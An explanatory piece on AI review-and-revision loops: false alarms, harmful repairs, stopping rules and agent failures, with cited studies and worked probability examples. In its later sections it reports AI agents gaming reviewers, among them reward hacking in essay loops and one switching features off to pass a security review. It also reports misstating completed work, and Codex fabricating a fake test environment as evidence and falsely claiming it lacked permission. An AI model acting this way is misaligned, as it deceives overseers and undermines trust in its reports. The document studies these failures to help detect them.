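In the study that added missing rules to specifications, the software gave the auditor the wrong program in 384 reviews. Automatic checks confirmed only that the program was identical under every version of the specification. The same wrong program was used each time, so the checks would have passed however often the software ran them. Astra did not find the mistake either. The agent found it while reading a rating sheet, when it noticed that a program returned exactly the value that the hidden tests were supposed to reject.

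## Invented defects and harmful repairs

Reviewers also report defects that do not exist. In a review loop, each false alarm resets the count of clean reviews to zero and triggers an unnecessary revision.

### How long sound work has to wait

Let q be the false-alarm rate, and suppose a loop stops after k clean reviews in a row. A sound report first has to collect k − 1 of them, which takes E(k − 1) reviews on average, and then pass one more. With probability q, that last review raises a flag and the count starts again from zero. So

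E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + q × E(k),

and since E(0) = 0, this works out to

E(k) = (1 − (1 − q)^k) / (q × (1 − q)^k).

Along the way, the report draws q × E(k) false alarms on average.

| False-alarm rate | Clean reviews required | Average reviews | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 14 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 25 | 5.0 |

If a reviewer always finds something, only a limit on rounds can end the loop. With the critic in Shrivastava's experiment, the limit ended the loop every time.

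These averages assume that the revisions do no harm. Suppose instead that each one has a damage rate d, and write a for (1 − q)^k, the chance that the next k reviews are all clean. The chance that a sound report finishes without any revision having damaged it is

a / (a + (1 − a) × d).

With the shop's false-alarm rate of 0.2 and a damage rate of 0.1, a sound report has a 91 percent chance of getting through the loop without being damaged if the loop requires three clean reviews in a row, and a 67 percent chance if it requires eight. A reviewer that detects the new defect six times in ten will almost never return eight clean reviews of the damaged report, so the loop will probably continue until some revision repairs it. But if the new defect looks sound to the reviewer, as half of the defective reports did in an earlier example, the damaged report passes as easily as a sound one. Requiring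 more clean reviews therefore protects well against damage the reviewer can detect, but it also creates more opportunities for damage the reviewer can't detect.

### Three reviewers instead of one

Adding reviewers is another way to be strict. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, tested this on C++ code from a short-video company with nearly 400 million daily users. They took reports of faults that had cost the company money, traced each fault to the code change that introduced it, and had AI reviewers read that change. Another model merged the reviewers' comments and, when there were three reviewers, dropped any comment that only one of them had made. In some runs, a validator model then reread the code and scored the comments again.

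The table gives results for a compressed version of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of the costly bugs the system found, and the second is the percentage of its comments that were wrong or irrelevant.

| Code shown to the reviewers | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Three and a validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines only | 9 / 86 | 13 / 97 | 11 / 90 |
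| The whole function around them | 16 / 80 | 20 / 92 | 11 / 89 |
| Lines that trace the assigned variables | 27 / 83 | 31 / 88 | 20 / 75 |
| The same, plus values read and functions called | 22 / 78 | 31 / 89 | 20 / 78 |

Three reviewers found more bugs than a single reviewer in every row, but a larger share of their comments was wrong, even though each comment needed support from two of them. Copies of one model apparently make some of the same mistakes. The validator removed many bad comments but also some good ones. In the third row, it reduced the share of bugs found from 31 to 20 percent. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of bugs out of 45, so the test set probably contained 45 bugs, and that drop would be from 14 bugs to 9.

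Every change in this test contained a real fault, so the study can't show how often the reviewers would have flagged a sound one, and the second figure in each cell is not a false-alarm rate in the sense used so far. Some of the bad comments Lu and colleagues describe asked for more error handling than the code needed. Others asked for a check on the result of an internal library that the company's programmers already knew to be reliable. A model that acted on comments like these would add code to a program that already worked.

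### What repeated revision does to a collection

Now suppose a loop revises every artifact in every round, whatever the reviewer reports. Let Q be the share of artifacts that are sound, r the repair rate and d the damage rate. After one more round the share is

Q × (1 − d) + (1 − Q) × r.

The share of sound drafts moves towards r/(r + d), where r is the repair rate and d is the damage rate, and each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − r − d. The arithmetic is the same as for the sentence that switched between wordings A and B. With a repair rate of 0.5 and a damage rate of 0.1, the long-run share is 83 percent. At these rates, revising improves a set of drafts if half are sound at the start, but makes it worse if 95 percent are.

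Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured both rates on code. They chose 20 programming competition problems at random and took 40 C++ programs that people had submitted for each. Some of the programs were correct and others were not, and their median length was about 40 lines. Two small models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, then repeatedly looked for bugs and fixed them, seeing only the current program each time. In one version of the loop, the model rewrote the whole file. In the other, it named the most important bug, if any, and supplied a passage to find and its replacement. A program counted as correct if it passed every hidden test.

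The table shows the results at temperature 0. The team calculated the rates over all rounds of each run. The last column gives r/(r + d), calculated from these rates.

| Model and type of edit | Starting program | Repair rate | Damage rate | Implied long-run share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, find and replace | Correct | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |
| Gemini, find and replace | Incorrect | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
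| Gemini, whole file | Correct | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| Gemini, whole file | Incorrect | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |
| Qwen, find and replace | Correct | 0.041 | 0.424 | 9% |
| Qwen, find and replace | Incorrect | 0.004 | 0.440 | 1% |
| Qwen, whole file | Correct | 0.016 | 0.099 | 14% |
| Qwen, whole file | Incorrect | 0.019 | 0.063 | 23% |

If every program were correct at the start, the rates in the first row would leave 71 percent correct after one round, 52 percent after two and 27 percent after five. The damage rate is higher than the repair rate in seven of the eight rows.

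The last column is only a rough guide. If every program had the same repair and damage rates, the starting point would not matter, but Gemini's whole-file edits imply a long-run share of 20 percent when starting from correct programs and 58 percent when starting from incorrect ones. Programs evidently differ in how easy they are to repair or break. Some damage rates for incorrect programs also rest on few cases, because a model can damage such a program only after repairing it. Many runs also stopped changing well before they could approach any long-run share.

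The task was also hard because the prompt contained the program but not the problem it was meant to solve, so a model had to guess the code's purpose from the code itself. The shop's reviewer would be in the same position if it had the script but no statement of what the shop wanted to know. The rates therefore describe small models fixing bugs without a standard for what the code should do, and should not be applied to a loop that has one.

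Some runs never settled. In one, Gemini changed a length calculation from "l − k + 1" to "l − k", then changed it back in the next round. Both times, Gemini wrote an explanation criticising the version that its edit then put in. Cycles like this were more common and longer when the model fixed one bug at a time, perhaps because rewriting the whole file lets it keep the logic consistent. In some cycles the program alternated between correct and incorrect, so whether the final version worked would depend on whether the round limit was odd or even.

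### Weighing the next repair

A loop could avoid much of this damage by estimating, before each revision, whether that revision is likely to help. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes the VRR-Stop rule, which makes this estimate from four rates: how often the reviewer misses a defect, how often it raises a false alarm, how often a revision repairs a defect, and how often a revision does damage.

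In each round, the rule collects eight votes on the current version and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability b that the version is sound. The expected gain from one more repair is then

(1 − b) × r − b × d.

The first term is the chance of fixing a defective version, and the second is the chance of breaking a sound one. The gain is positive only while b is below r/(r + d), which is also the long-run share. After a repair, b becomes b × (1 − d) + (1 − b) × r, and votes are collected on the new version. A developer can also require a minimum gain to account for the cost of a round.

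Suppose b, the probability that the shop's report is sound, starts at 50 percent, and the shop takes one vote at a time. With a repair rate of 0.5 and a damage rate of 0.1, the threshold is 83 percent. Each clean vote halves the odds of a defect, so two votes raise b to 80 percent and a third raises it to 89, which passes the threshold. If the repair rate is only 0.1, the threshold falls to 50 percent and one clean vote is enough. So the number of clean reviews to wait for depends on the revising model as well as the reviewer, because there is little point in searching hard for defects that the next revision will probably fail to fix.

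The rule's only options are to accept the version or repair it. At 80 percent, it would require a repair even though both votes were clean, when a third vote might be more sensible. It also accounts for only the next repair.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule mainly on GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. To simulate a harmful reviser, they corrupted the repairing model's copy of the problem while the reviewer kept the original. In one case, the model had correctly calculated a charge of 75 dollars from a fee that applied every 10 minutes, but the answer got only four of eight votes. The repairing model then received a copy that gave the interval as 17 minutes and changed the answer to 40 dollars. The reviewer gave the new answer six votes.

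The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct. The last column shows VRR-Guard, a simpler fallback that keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if a new one gets at least five more votes out of eight.

| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | Keep-best fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, true copy | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted copy | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
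| Llama-3-8B, corrupted copy | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

In the second row, VRR-Stop finished 60.6 points above five fixed repairs, the result that Wu and colleagues emphasise. But it was only 2.2 points above making no repairs, and the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. Nearly all of the benefit came from avoiding repairs, since the rule averaged 0.72 per problem. With an accurate copy of the problem, the damage rate was only 0.02, and five fixed repairs did better than VRR-Stop.

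In the Llama row, the reviewer accepted about 39 percent of correct answers and 36 percent of incorrect ones, so its votes barely distinguished the two. From those votes, the program estimated that the reviewer rejected 8 percent of correct answers, when the true false-alarm rate was 61 percent. Each rejection then looked like strong evidence of a mistake, and the loop kept repairing correct answers. Increasing the calibration sample from 120 problems to 300 made the false-alarm estimate worse. The fallback avoided the collapse because it doesn't need the estimates.

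Its caution also blocks good repairs. At the shop's rates, if the eight votes were independent, a defective version would replace a sound one about once in 50,000 attempts, but a corrected version would replace one with the refund mistake only 24 percent of the time, because it needs such a large lead. Copies of one reviewer are unlikely to be independent, so both figures probably overstate how well the votes separate good versions from bad.

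### Later rounds repair less

VRR-Stop takes its repair and damage rates from the first round of revision. Measurements from later rounds suggest that this makes further repairs look better than they are.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (*SEPAL*, 2026) built a system in which a critic comments on an answer and a second model revises it, over four rounds. Three such pairs work separately on each question and then vote. The team ran the system with five open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on five sets of short-answer questions, and compared the vote after each round with the vote before any revision.

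After the first revision, 6.50 percent of all questions had gone from wrong to right and 3.19 percent from right to wrong. After the fourth, the figures were 7.79 and 4.07 percent. Average accuracy rose from 72.6 to 75.9 percent in the first round, and the next three rounds together added only 0.4 points. The later rounds still corrected errors, but they spoiled about seven answers for every ten they fixed. Over those rounds, the total gain grew from 5.7 to 6.9 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but shrank from 4.0 to 3.3 points on BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks.

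Those first-round figures amount to a repair rate of 0.24 and a damage rate of 0.04. If both rates had stayed constant, accuracy would have reached about 81 percent after four rounds, but it reached only 76.3 percent. Accuracy also fell short of the constant-rate prediction in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. With the true copy of the problem, first-round repair and damage rates of 0.423 and 0.020 predict 94 percent accuracy after five repairs, but the measured accuracy was 87.5 percent. With the corrupted copy, rates of 0.320 and 0.786 predict 29 percent, but the measured accuracy was 11.6 percent.

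The likely reason is that some errors are harder to fix than others, which also weakens repeated reviews. The first revision fixes the easier errors, so the remaining ones have a lower repair rate than the average. In the corrupted setting, many of the wrong answers left after the first round were also the repairing model's own, and a model that still has the wrong copy of the problem is unlikely to change them. A developer who measures the rates only once, on first drafts, will therefore tend to set the threshold too high and revise for too long.

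### Larger and newer models

The models in these repair experiments were all small. Xiang and colleagues compared two larger ones from 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and their counts of fixed and broken programs give the same two rates. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's code, the repair rate was 0.30 and the damage rate was 0.12, which puts the threshold at 71 percent. Since 91 percent of Claude's programs already worked, a review that could rewrite them was likely to do harm, and it did. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's code, the rates were 0.79 and 0.06, which puts the threshold at 93 percent, well above the 72 percent of programs that worked at the start.

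So larger models can also do more damage than repair, although Claude had only 10 failing programs, too few to estimate its repair rate precisely. The net effect also depends heavily on the draft. When Claude reviewed its own code in the same study, it fixed failing programs at about ten times the rate it broke working ones, but the gains and losses cancelled out because there were ten times as many working programs as failing ones.

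A model can also do much less damage when its task is less open-ended, as GPT-5.1 did when Peitek and colleagues asked it only to make Java files more readable.

### Why models report faults that do not exist

Small changes to the prompt greatly raised or lowered the number of false alarms in Dong's experiments. The prompt probably also explains why paraphrases kept changing while published abstracts settled.

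The lack of an acceptable way to report no faults can't fully explain why reviewers invent them. In the find-and-replace version of the bug-fixing loop, Wang-Lin and colleagues told the model that the program "may or may not contain bugs" and to write "None" if it found nothing. Gemini still damaged correct programs at a rate of 0.293. Its damage rate was lower with the whole-file prompt, which asked only for the corrected program. The two prompts differ in other ways too, so permission to find nothing may still help, but it was not enough to prevent the damage.

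Sometimes the model seems simply to have misjudged the code. Wang-Lin and colleagues looked for signs of this inside Qwen:

1. They asked the model whether each program contained a bug and kept the cases in which it was more than 90 percent confident either way.
2. They averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for the programs it judged buggy and for those it judged clean.
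3. They subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations that separates the two judgments.
4. They ran the bug-fixing loop again while adding some of this direction to the activations, or taking some away.

When the team subtracted some of the direction, the model stopped editing, so it left the correct programs correct but fixed none of the incorrect ones. In a program that printed "Hello, Word!", the unaltered model spotted the typo, but the altered one accepted the text as correct. When the team added the direction instead, the model wrote that a program with no error "is correct and contains a bug".

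The team concludes that the model has an internal representation of buggy code, and that invented bugs activate it just as real ones do. If so, when the model reports an invented bug, the report matches its internal assessment of the program, which is wrong. However, the evidence comes from a single small model, and the representation might reflect a general tendency to object rather than a judgment about bugs. The team also found that the representation affected how many problems the model counted when asked to list several kinds, which fits both interpretations. In either case, weakening the representation suppresses real findings along with invented ones, much as Lu's validator did.

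Another suggestion is that models prefer to keep working. The bug-fixing experiment gives some evidence against that as a general explanation. The model had no record of previous rounds, so it was very unlikely to have been trying to prolong the loop. An agent that remembers its earlier work might behave differently, which could be tested by running the same loop with and without the history.

Training could also be responsible, if the people or models that grade reviews during training prefer reviews with findings to reviews without any. This is plausible, but none of these experiments compared reviewers trained with and without such grades. Ren and colleagues instead rewarded their critics for feedback that led to correct answers. This training raised average accuracy by 0.57 points over untrained critics, while having any critic at all raised it by 3.4 points. The reward somewhat improved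 feedback in small models, but the study doesn't show how an unsuitable reward would affect larger ones.

The reviewer in the bug-fixing experiment may have invented defects simply because it had no problem statement. A reviewer that doesn't know what the code is for has to guess, and sound code will often conflict with the guess. The reviewer could then object to the code even if it was willing to report nothing.

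### Reporting without repairing

Some of the harm comes from sending a reviewer's findings directly to the model that makes changes. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, separates reporting a problem from fixing it. A model that is fixing one bug and notices others should point them out but not necessarily fix them. The same passage treats a request to improve an essay's flow as a reason to leave its content largely unchanged. Anthropic intends its models to behave this way but acknowledges that they may not always do so.

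A developer can also give the loop a goal that an invented bug doesn't affect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a /goal command that takes a condition such as a set of tests passing, according to its documentation. A reviewer's complaint about sound code then doesn't keep the loop running unless a test fails, but this works only for defects that the tests cover.

If the shop followed the advice to report defects without repairing them, the false alarm about customers counted twice would become a note beside the script. Someone could check it in a minute or two against the line that removes duplicates, and the report would stay unchanged in the meantime. But that person would have to read the notes, and if nearly nine in ten are wrong, as they were with three reviewers in Lu's study, they might overlook the one about refunds.

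## Stopping too early

Reviewers who never communicate can all miss the same defect, and the revision loop then stops too early even though everyone followed the rules. Agents' actions inside the loop can also end it too early, as when one agent talks another out of a correct objection, the writing model tailors the text to the reviewer without fixing it, or an agent reports that the work is finished without checking.

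### A reviewer and its critic

The rule in *Adversarial Review*, that a reviewer and a critic must both approve at the first attempt, is the last step of a longer procedure. Qiu and Gill designed it for coding agents:

1. The coding agent writes a version of the program. Nobody edits it during the next three steps.
2. A reviewer reads the program and either approves it or asks for changes.
3. A critic reads the program and the review, then judges whether the reported bugs are real and whether the reviewer missed any.
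4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds, and they continue until they agree on one review or reach a limit of five exchanges.
5. The loop stops if the reviewer approved at once and the critic agreed at once. Otherwise the coding agent edits the program, and a new reviewer and critic start again.

Qiu and Gill tested this on 105 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. They compared it with simpler kinds of review and with MARS, a system in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent weighs their reports.

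| Method | All problems solved | Hard problems solved (of 57) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 |
| Writer reviews its own code | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 77% | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 82% | 39 |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 43 |

One or two ordinary reviewers made no real difference, but with the reviewer and critic together, the coding agent solved eight more hard problems than it did with no review. Some of that gain may come from extra revision. The coding agent edited its program only once with one or two reviewers and at most twice with MARS, while the new procedure continued until the reviewer and critic both approved at the same time. The comparison can't separate the benefit of their argument from the benefit of more rounds.

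Fourteen of the 57 hard programs still failed the hidden tests. If the loop ended by its own rule each time, a reviewer and a critic had approved all 14 without discussion.

### When the critic gives way

Qiu and Gill also tested the reviewer and critic without any editing, on 100 real proposals for code changes. Another model compared their comments with those of the human reviewers. The F1 score combines the share of the system's comments that matched a human comment with the share of human comments that the system matched. The reviewer and critic scored 0.457, lower than a single reviewer (0.495) or two separate ones (0.503).

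In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic objected. Qiu and Gill later checked the objection by hand and confirmed it was correct. But after the reviewer replied with a confident argument that cited no code, the critic agreed, and the final review omitted the bug. MARS, whose reviewers don't talk to each other, found it.

Qiu and Gill addressed this by making disagreement more specific. The critic now had to agree, cite code that contradicted the review, or state a concern without such code. If the critic stated a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that either confirmed the bug or ruled it out. With these instructions the score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods compared.

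That is encouraging, but they wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the lead over two separate reviewers could easily be smaller on new material. The score also penalises a correct comment that no human made. They didn't use the new instructions in their tests of writing and repairing code, so it is unclear whether citing evidence stops a loop from ending too early.

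### What immediate approval is worth

The shop's reviewer approves 4 in 10 reports with the refund mistake and 8 in 10 sound ones. Suppose the shop adds a critic. If the critic were just as accurate and judged independently, approval by both would count as two clean reviews and lower a 50 percent chance of the mistake to 20 percent. If the critic instead agreed with every approval, the chance would be 33 percent, the same as after the reviewer's approval alone.

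A real critic is probably somewhere in between, because it reads the reviewer's verdict before giving its own. Suppose it objects to 3 in 10 wrong approvals and 1 in 10 correct ones. Both agents then approve 28 percent of the defective reports and 72 percent of the sound ones without any argument, so a report approved this way has a 28 percent chance of being defective. If the loop accepted any eventual agreement and the critic always gave way, that chance would go back up to 33 percent. Counting the critic's first opinion, before the reviewer can argue, therefore makes the rule somewhat more reliable.

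The gain is easy to lose. In the case of the dropped bug, the critic's initial objection would have kept a full loop from stopping immediately. But the agreed review listed no fault, so the coding agent would have had nothing to repair, and a new reviewer and critic, unaware of the objection, would have read much the same program. If the shop allows a second attempt on an unchanged report, 48 percent of defective reports and 92 percent of sound ones pass within two attempts, and the chance that a passing report is defective rises to 34 percent.

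Immediate approval by both agents is therefore a stricter test than one clean review. How much stricter depends on how often the critic objects to wrong approvals compared with correct ones, which we can't determine from the published pass rates.

### Debates that settle too soon

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. They found premature consensus in 71 percent of the failed debates and 20 percent of a sample of successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 percent of both groups, but the groups differed in whether the agents recovered. The agents kept a wrong view of what the question was about in 60 percent of the failed debates and 8 percent of the successful ones.

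Many of the failures emerged in the second round, just after the agents first saw each other's answers. Increasing the team from three to seven agents didn't significantly reduce failures, and it made the group more likely to suppress a correct minority answer. Letting the agents look up evidence helped much more, cutting the failure rate from 75 to 36 percent on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents.

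The debates used open models, many of them small, and a language model did most of the labelling. Hindsight may explain part of the gap, because a consensus probably looks more premature to a labeller who knows the answer was wrong. The team hid the outcome when labelling the successful debates, but the failed ones came from a collection of known failures.

### Fitting the work to the reviewer

The writing model can also adapt to the reviewer, which makes approval easier to get. *Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what the score should measure. The term usually refers to training, but *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found it in a review loop where no model was being trained.

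The loop edited college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored the essay from 1 to 10 on a written rubric and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities scored the versions on the same rubric. Three of them read each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's scores rose far above the human scores. People rated the last version lower than the one before it, while the model's scores stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores improved in the later rounds.

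One of the published runs shows that a score may mean little. The judge raised an essay's score for details and development from 5 to 9 over two edits. Those edits mostly swapped words (an "occasional passing car" became "the sporadic passing of cars") and added two general sentences about leadership at the end. The writer then returned the essay unchanged, and the judge gave it a 7. A rule that stopped at 9 would have relied on a score the judge did not repeat.

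Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the earlier versions or influencing the edits. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation wasn't simply due to GPT-3.5 scoring essays too high in general. In the loop, the gap between model and human scores was clear when the judge and the writer were given the same number of earlier versions. It was not statistically significant when one was given more than the other, though with only 23 essays in each setting, a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

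These results favour a fresh reviewer in every round, but the outside judge's comments never reached the writer, so the writer had no chance to adapt to them. The team's explanation is that the judge and the writer, as copies of one model, misread the rubric in the same way. If so, a fresh copy might still accept the result once its comments start to shape the edits.

The same thing could happen to the shop's report. Suppose the reviewer asks why the email worked so well, and the model adds a paragraph on how reminders bring back forgetful customers. The refund mistake is still there, but the finding is now more convincing, and the reviewer's detection rate for this report drops from 0.6 to 0.3. After three clean reviews, the chance of a defect is then 40 percent instead of 11 percent. Anyone who measured the detection rate only on first drafts would miss the drop.

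### Passing by removing the work

More recent studies have found the same problem with automatic scores. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code. Some models had learned in training to write trivial code that scored well. Other fixes passed the analyzer, a program that counts quality problems, but did not satisfy reviewers.

Kadam also ran a loop that sent the analyzer's findings back to the writing model. The loop beat the simpler method of generating several programs and keeping the best one, but only on the analyzer's counts. A separate judge rated the loop's code lower for every model.

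Trivial code scores well because there is little in it to criticise. A model could go further and remove whatever the reviewer might object to. Willison (2026), in *71 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”*, quotes an example from Jacob Sansbury's essay *How I Built the Most AI-Pilled Company in the World*. Sansbury's company makes Spawn, an online game that AI agents develop largely on their own. After a security review, the company had GPT-6 Astra apply the fixes. Sansbury writes that Astra "made the insecure things secure by turning them off", and every feature stopped working.

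This is one anecdote, and the instructions may have encouraged Astra to switch the features off. Astra also marked them to be turned back on after the fixes, so it wasn't hiding anything. But a reviewer who looked only for security holes would probably have approved the result, because attackers can't exploit a feature that is switched off.

The shop's standard has a similar gap, because it covers only wrong numbers and conclusions. A model could try to satisfy it by deleting the comparison between the two groups of customers. The shop can close the gap by also requiring the report to answer whether the email brings customers back.

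### Declaring the work finished

Some loops, such as Codex's /goal loop, stop when the agent doing the work judges that it has reached its goal. The decision then depends on the agent's own account of its work.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types, with the help of six expert annotators. In the latest version of the paper, premature termination accounted for 6.2 percent of failures, missing or incomplete verification for 8.2 percent, and incorrect verification for 9.1 percent, nearly a quarter in total. These figures are shares of all failures, not the chance that a given run will stop too early. Systems with a verifier often checked only superficial things, so a checking step doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught.

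The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2025. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same 14 types to failed runs of newer agents and found that the two most common were incorrect verification and ignoring another agent's input. Such failures are also easy to overlook. In *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75 percent of the failures in multi-agent systems produced no error message and could be seen only by inspecting the output.

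An agent's decision to submit its work may not indicate whether the work is right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises Mehta's analysis of 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted an answer every time but solved only 44 percent of the tasks. Its wrong answers were often the same from run to run, so comparing runs wouldn't have exposed them.

Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, and compared their final reports with the records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

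Several of the nine reports contained assurances that code worked, although its final version had never been run. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but it had run only earlier versions, all of which differed from the delivered file.

Passing tests just before claiming success may not help much either. The agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran tests for almost every request, and for about 60 percent of requests the last run passed and the agent then claimed success. Yet a passing last run was not associated with fewer silent misses, the study's term for failures the agent did not bring to the user's attention. The estimated odds of a silent miss were 1.33 times as high after a passing run, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.98, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight benefit to a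 substantial disadvantage. The comparison is observational, and agents may have tested more carefully on harder requests.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) suggests how an agent can test its work and still overstate it. Of the unfaithful claims the study collected from agents' reports, 235, or 69 percent, exaggerated what the work achieved. In the largest group, 110 claims, agents presented unfinished work as complete. In 71, they promised behaviour under conditions the code did not handle, and in 56, they treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked.

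In one case, an agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But neither test covered a table that already had a certain kind of key, and for those tables the code exited before adding the indexes.

Other experiments found few false claims of this sort. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and software small coding tasks with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. But even zero cases in 12 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 22 percent, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

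### Error, pressure and deception

An agent may falsely claim that its work is complete because of an honest error, pressure to finish, or deception. Comparing the claim with the work can show that it is false, and comparing it with the log can also show whether the agent had any basis for it. Neither comparison shows why the agent made the claim.

The database case looks like an error, because the agent drew too broad a conclusion from two passing tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had less excuse, since it had never run the file it vouched for. But its log would look the same whether it lost track of its last edit or knew about it and didn't mention it.

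Tampering with the tests would be stronger evidence of deception. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened for this in an experiment with four coding agents. It confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more than it had done. But no agent marked a test to be skipped, and the screen found no case where an agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. The screen was narrow, so it can't rule out other kinds of manipulation.

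Researchers could test whether pressure makes agents stop too early by giving them the same unfinished work with different deadlines or budgets and comparing how often they claim to be done. *Low-Cost Assays* studied a related pressure, in which a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. In six replies, Claude Code and three other configurations never went along with the user without pointing out the contradiction, while Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning it every time. This shows that some systems give in to an insistent user, but not that pressure would make them claim unfinished work is done.

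The clearest account of apparent deception comes from the programmer Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Luu asked Codex, which was running an early version of GPT-5, to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex first named a change outside the dates Luu had given, then others that were obviously wrong. After Luu rejected these, it named a plausible one and claimed that a test had confirmed it.

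Luu asked for a video made in the normal test environment. Codex replied that it didn't have permission, which Luu says was untrue, and offered a different recording. That video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu was suspicious, tried both versions by hand, and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment in which the bug would appear to occur.

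This goes further than an unsupported claim, because Codex produced false evidence. Luu calls it a fabrication, and the manual check supports this. The cause is less clear. Luu had rejected several answers and then asked for a video of the bug, so Codex may have taken its task to be producing such a video. Its behavior would look much the same whether it was responding to pressure or trying to deceive, and a single incident can't show how often this happens or whether newer models do it.

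Luu still asks agents for videos of bugs, and finds that the request alone somewhat reduces false reports. Having separate agents examine the video and the code that produced it helps further. The video of the fake bug was convincing, and a reviewer could have discovered only from the code behind it that the browser wasn't the real one.

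## Deciding whether another round is worth it

A developer can estimate whether one more round would leave the artifact better or worse, even without being able to see whether the defects are gone. Deciding whether to stop then means weighing the round's benefits against its drawbacks. Statisticians worked out such comparisons for proofreaders and software testers in the 1980s.

### The gain from one more round

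A round improves a defective artifact only if the reviewer flags it and the revision then repairs it. It harms a sound artifact only if the reviewer raises a false alarm and the revision then does damage. If b is the chance that the artifact is sound, one more round changes that chance by

(1 − b) × detection rate × repair rate − b × false-alarm rate × damage rate.

With the shop's detection rate of 0.6, false-alarm rate of 0.2, repair rate of 0.5 and damage rate of 0.1, the gain is 14 percentage points when b is 50 percent and 4.4 points when b is 80 percent. It reaches zero when b is 93.75 percent. At 95 percent, the round makes the report worse by 0.4 points on average, even if the review is free.

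This limit of 93.75 percent is higher than the 83 percent in Wu and colleagues' rule because it applies before the reviewer reads the report, while theirs applies when a revision is about to start. The two limits agree once a flag is taken into account. At 93.75 percent, the odds that the report is sound are 15 to 1, and a flag divides them by 3, which leaves 5 to 1, or 83 percent.

To bring in money, multiply the gain by the loss that a remaining defect would cause and compare the result with the price of a round. If a round costs $2, the shop should stop at these points:

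| Loss from a remaining defect | Stop once b reaches |
|---|---|
| $10 | 31% |
| $100 | 87.5% |
| $1,000 | 93.1% |
| $1,000,000 | 93.75% |

Higher stakes justify more rounds at first, but they make almost no difference near 93.75 percent, where another round does about as much harm as good. To raise that limit, the shop has to reduce the harm. Cutting either the false-alarm rate or the damage rate to a tenth of its current value raises the limit to 99.3 percent.

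The calculation treats the next round as the last. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter, calls this a one-stage look-ahead rule. The rule is right whenever it favours continuing, but when it favours stopping, looking further ahead may still favour continuing, unless the problem is *monotone*. In a monotone problem, once the rule favours stopping, it will keep doing so whatever happens later.

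A review loop doesn't always make progress, because a flag can reverse it. When a report is at 95 percent, the shop's reviewer raises a flag 22 percent of the time. The revision that follows leaves the report at about 85 percent, where another round is worth 3 points. If the shop plans for that second round, the 0.4-point loss from a single round becomes a gain of about 0.25 points. But the gain depends on the second reviewer catching what the first revision broke or failed to fix. If the second reviewer's detection rate is below about 0.45, the two rounds together do more harm than good.

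After one flag, the shop would do better to get another review of the same version and revise only if both reviewers flag it. At 95 percent, this gains about 0.5 points, provided the reviewers' errors are independent. Used this way, a free review can still be useful at that stage.

### How many times to proofread

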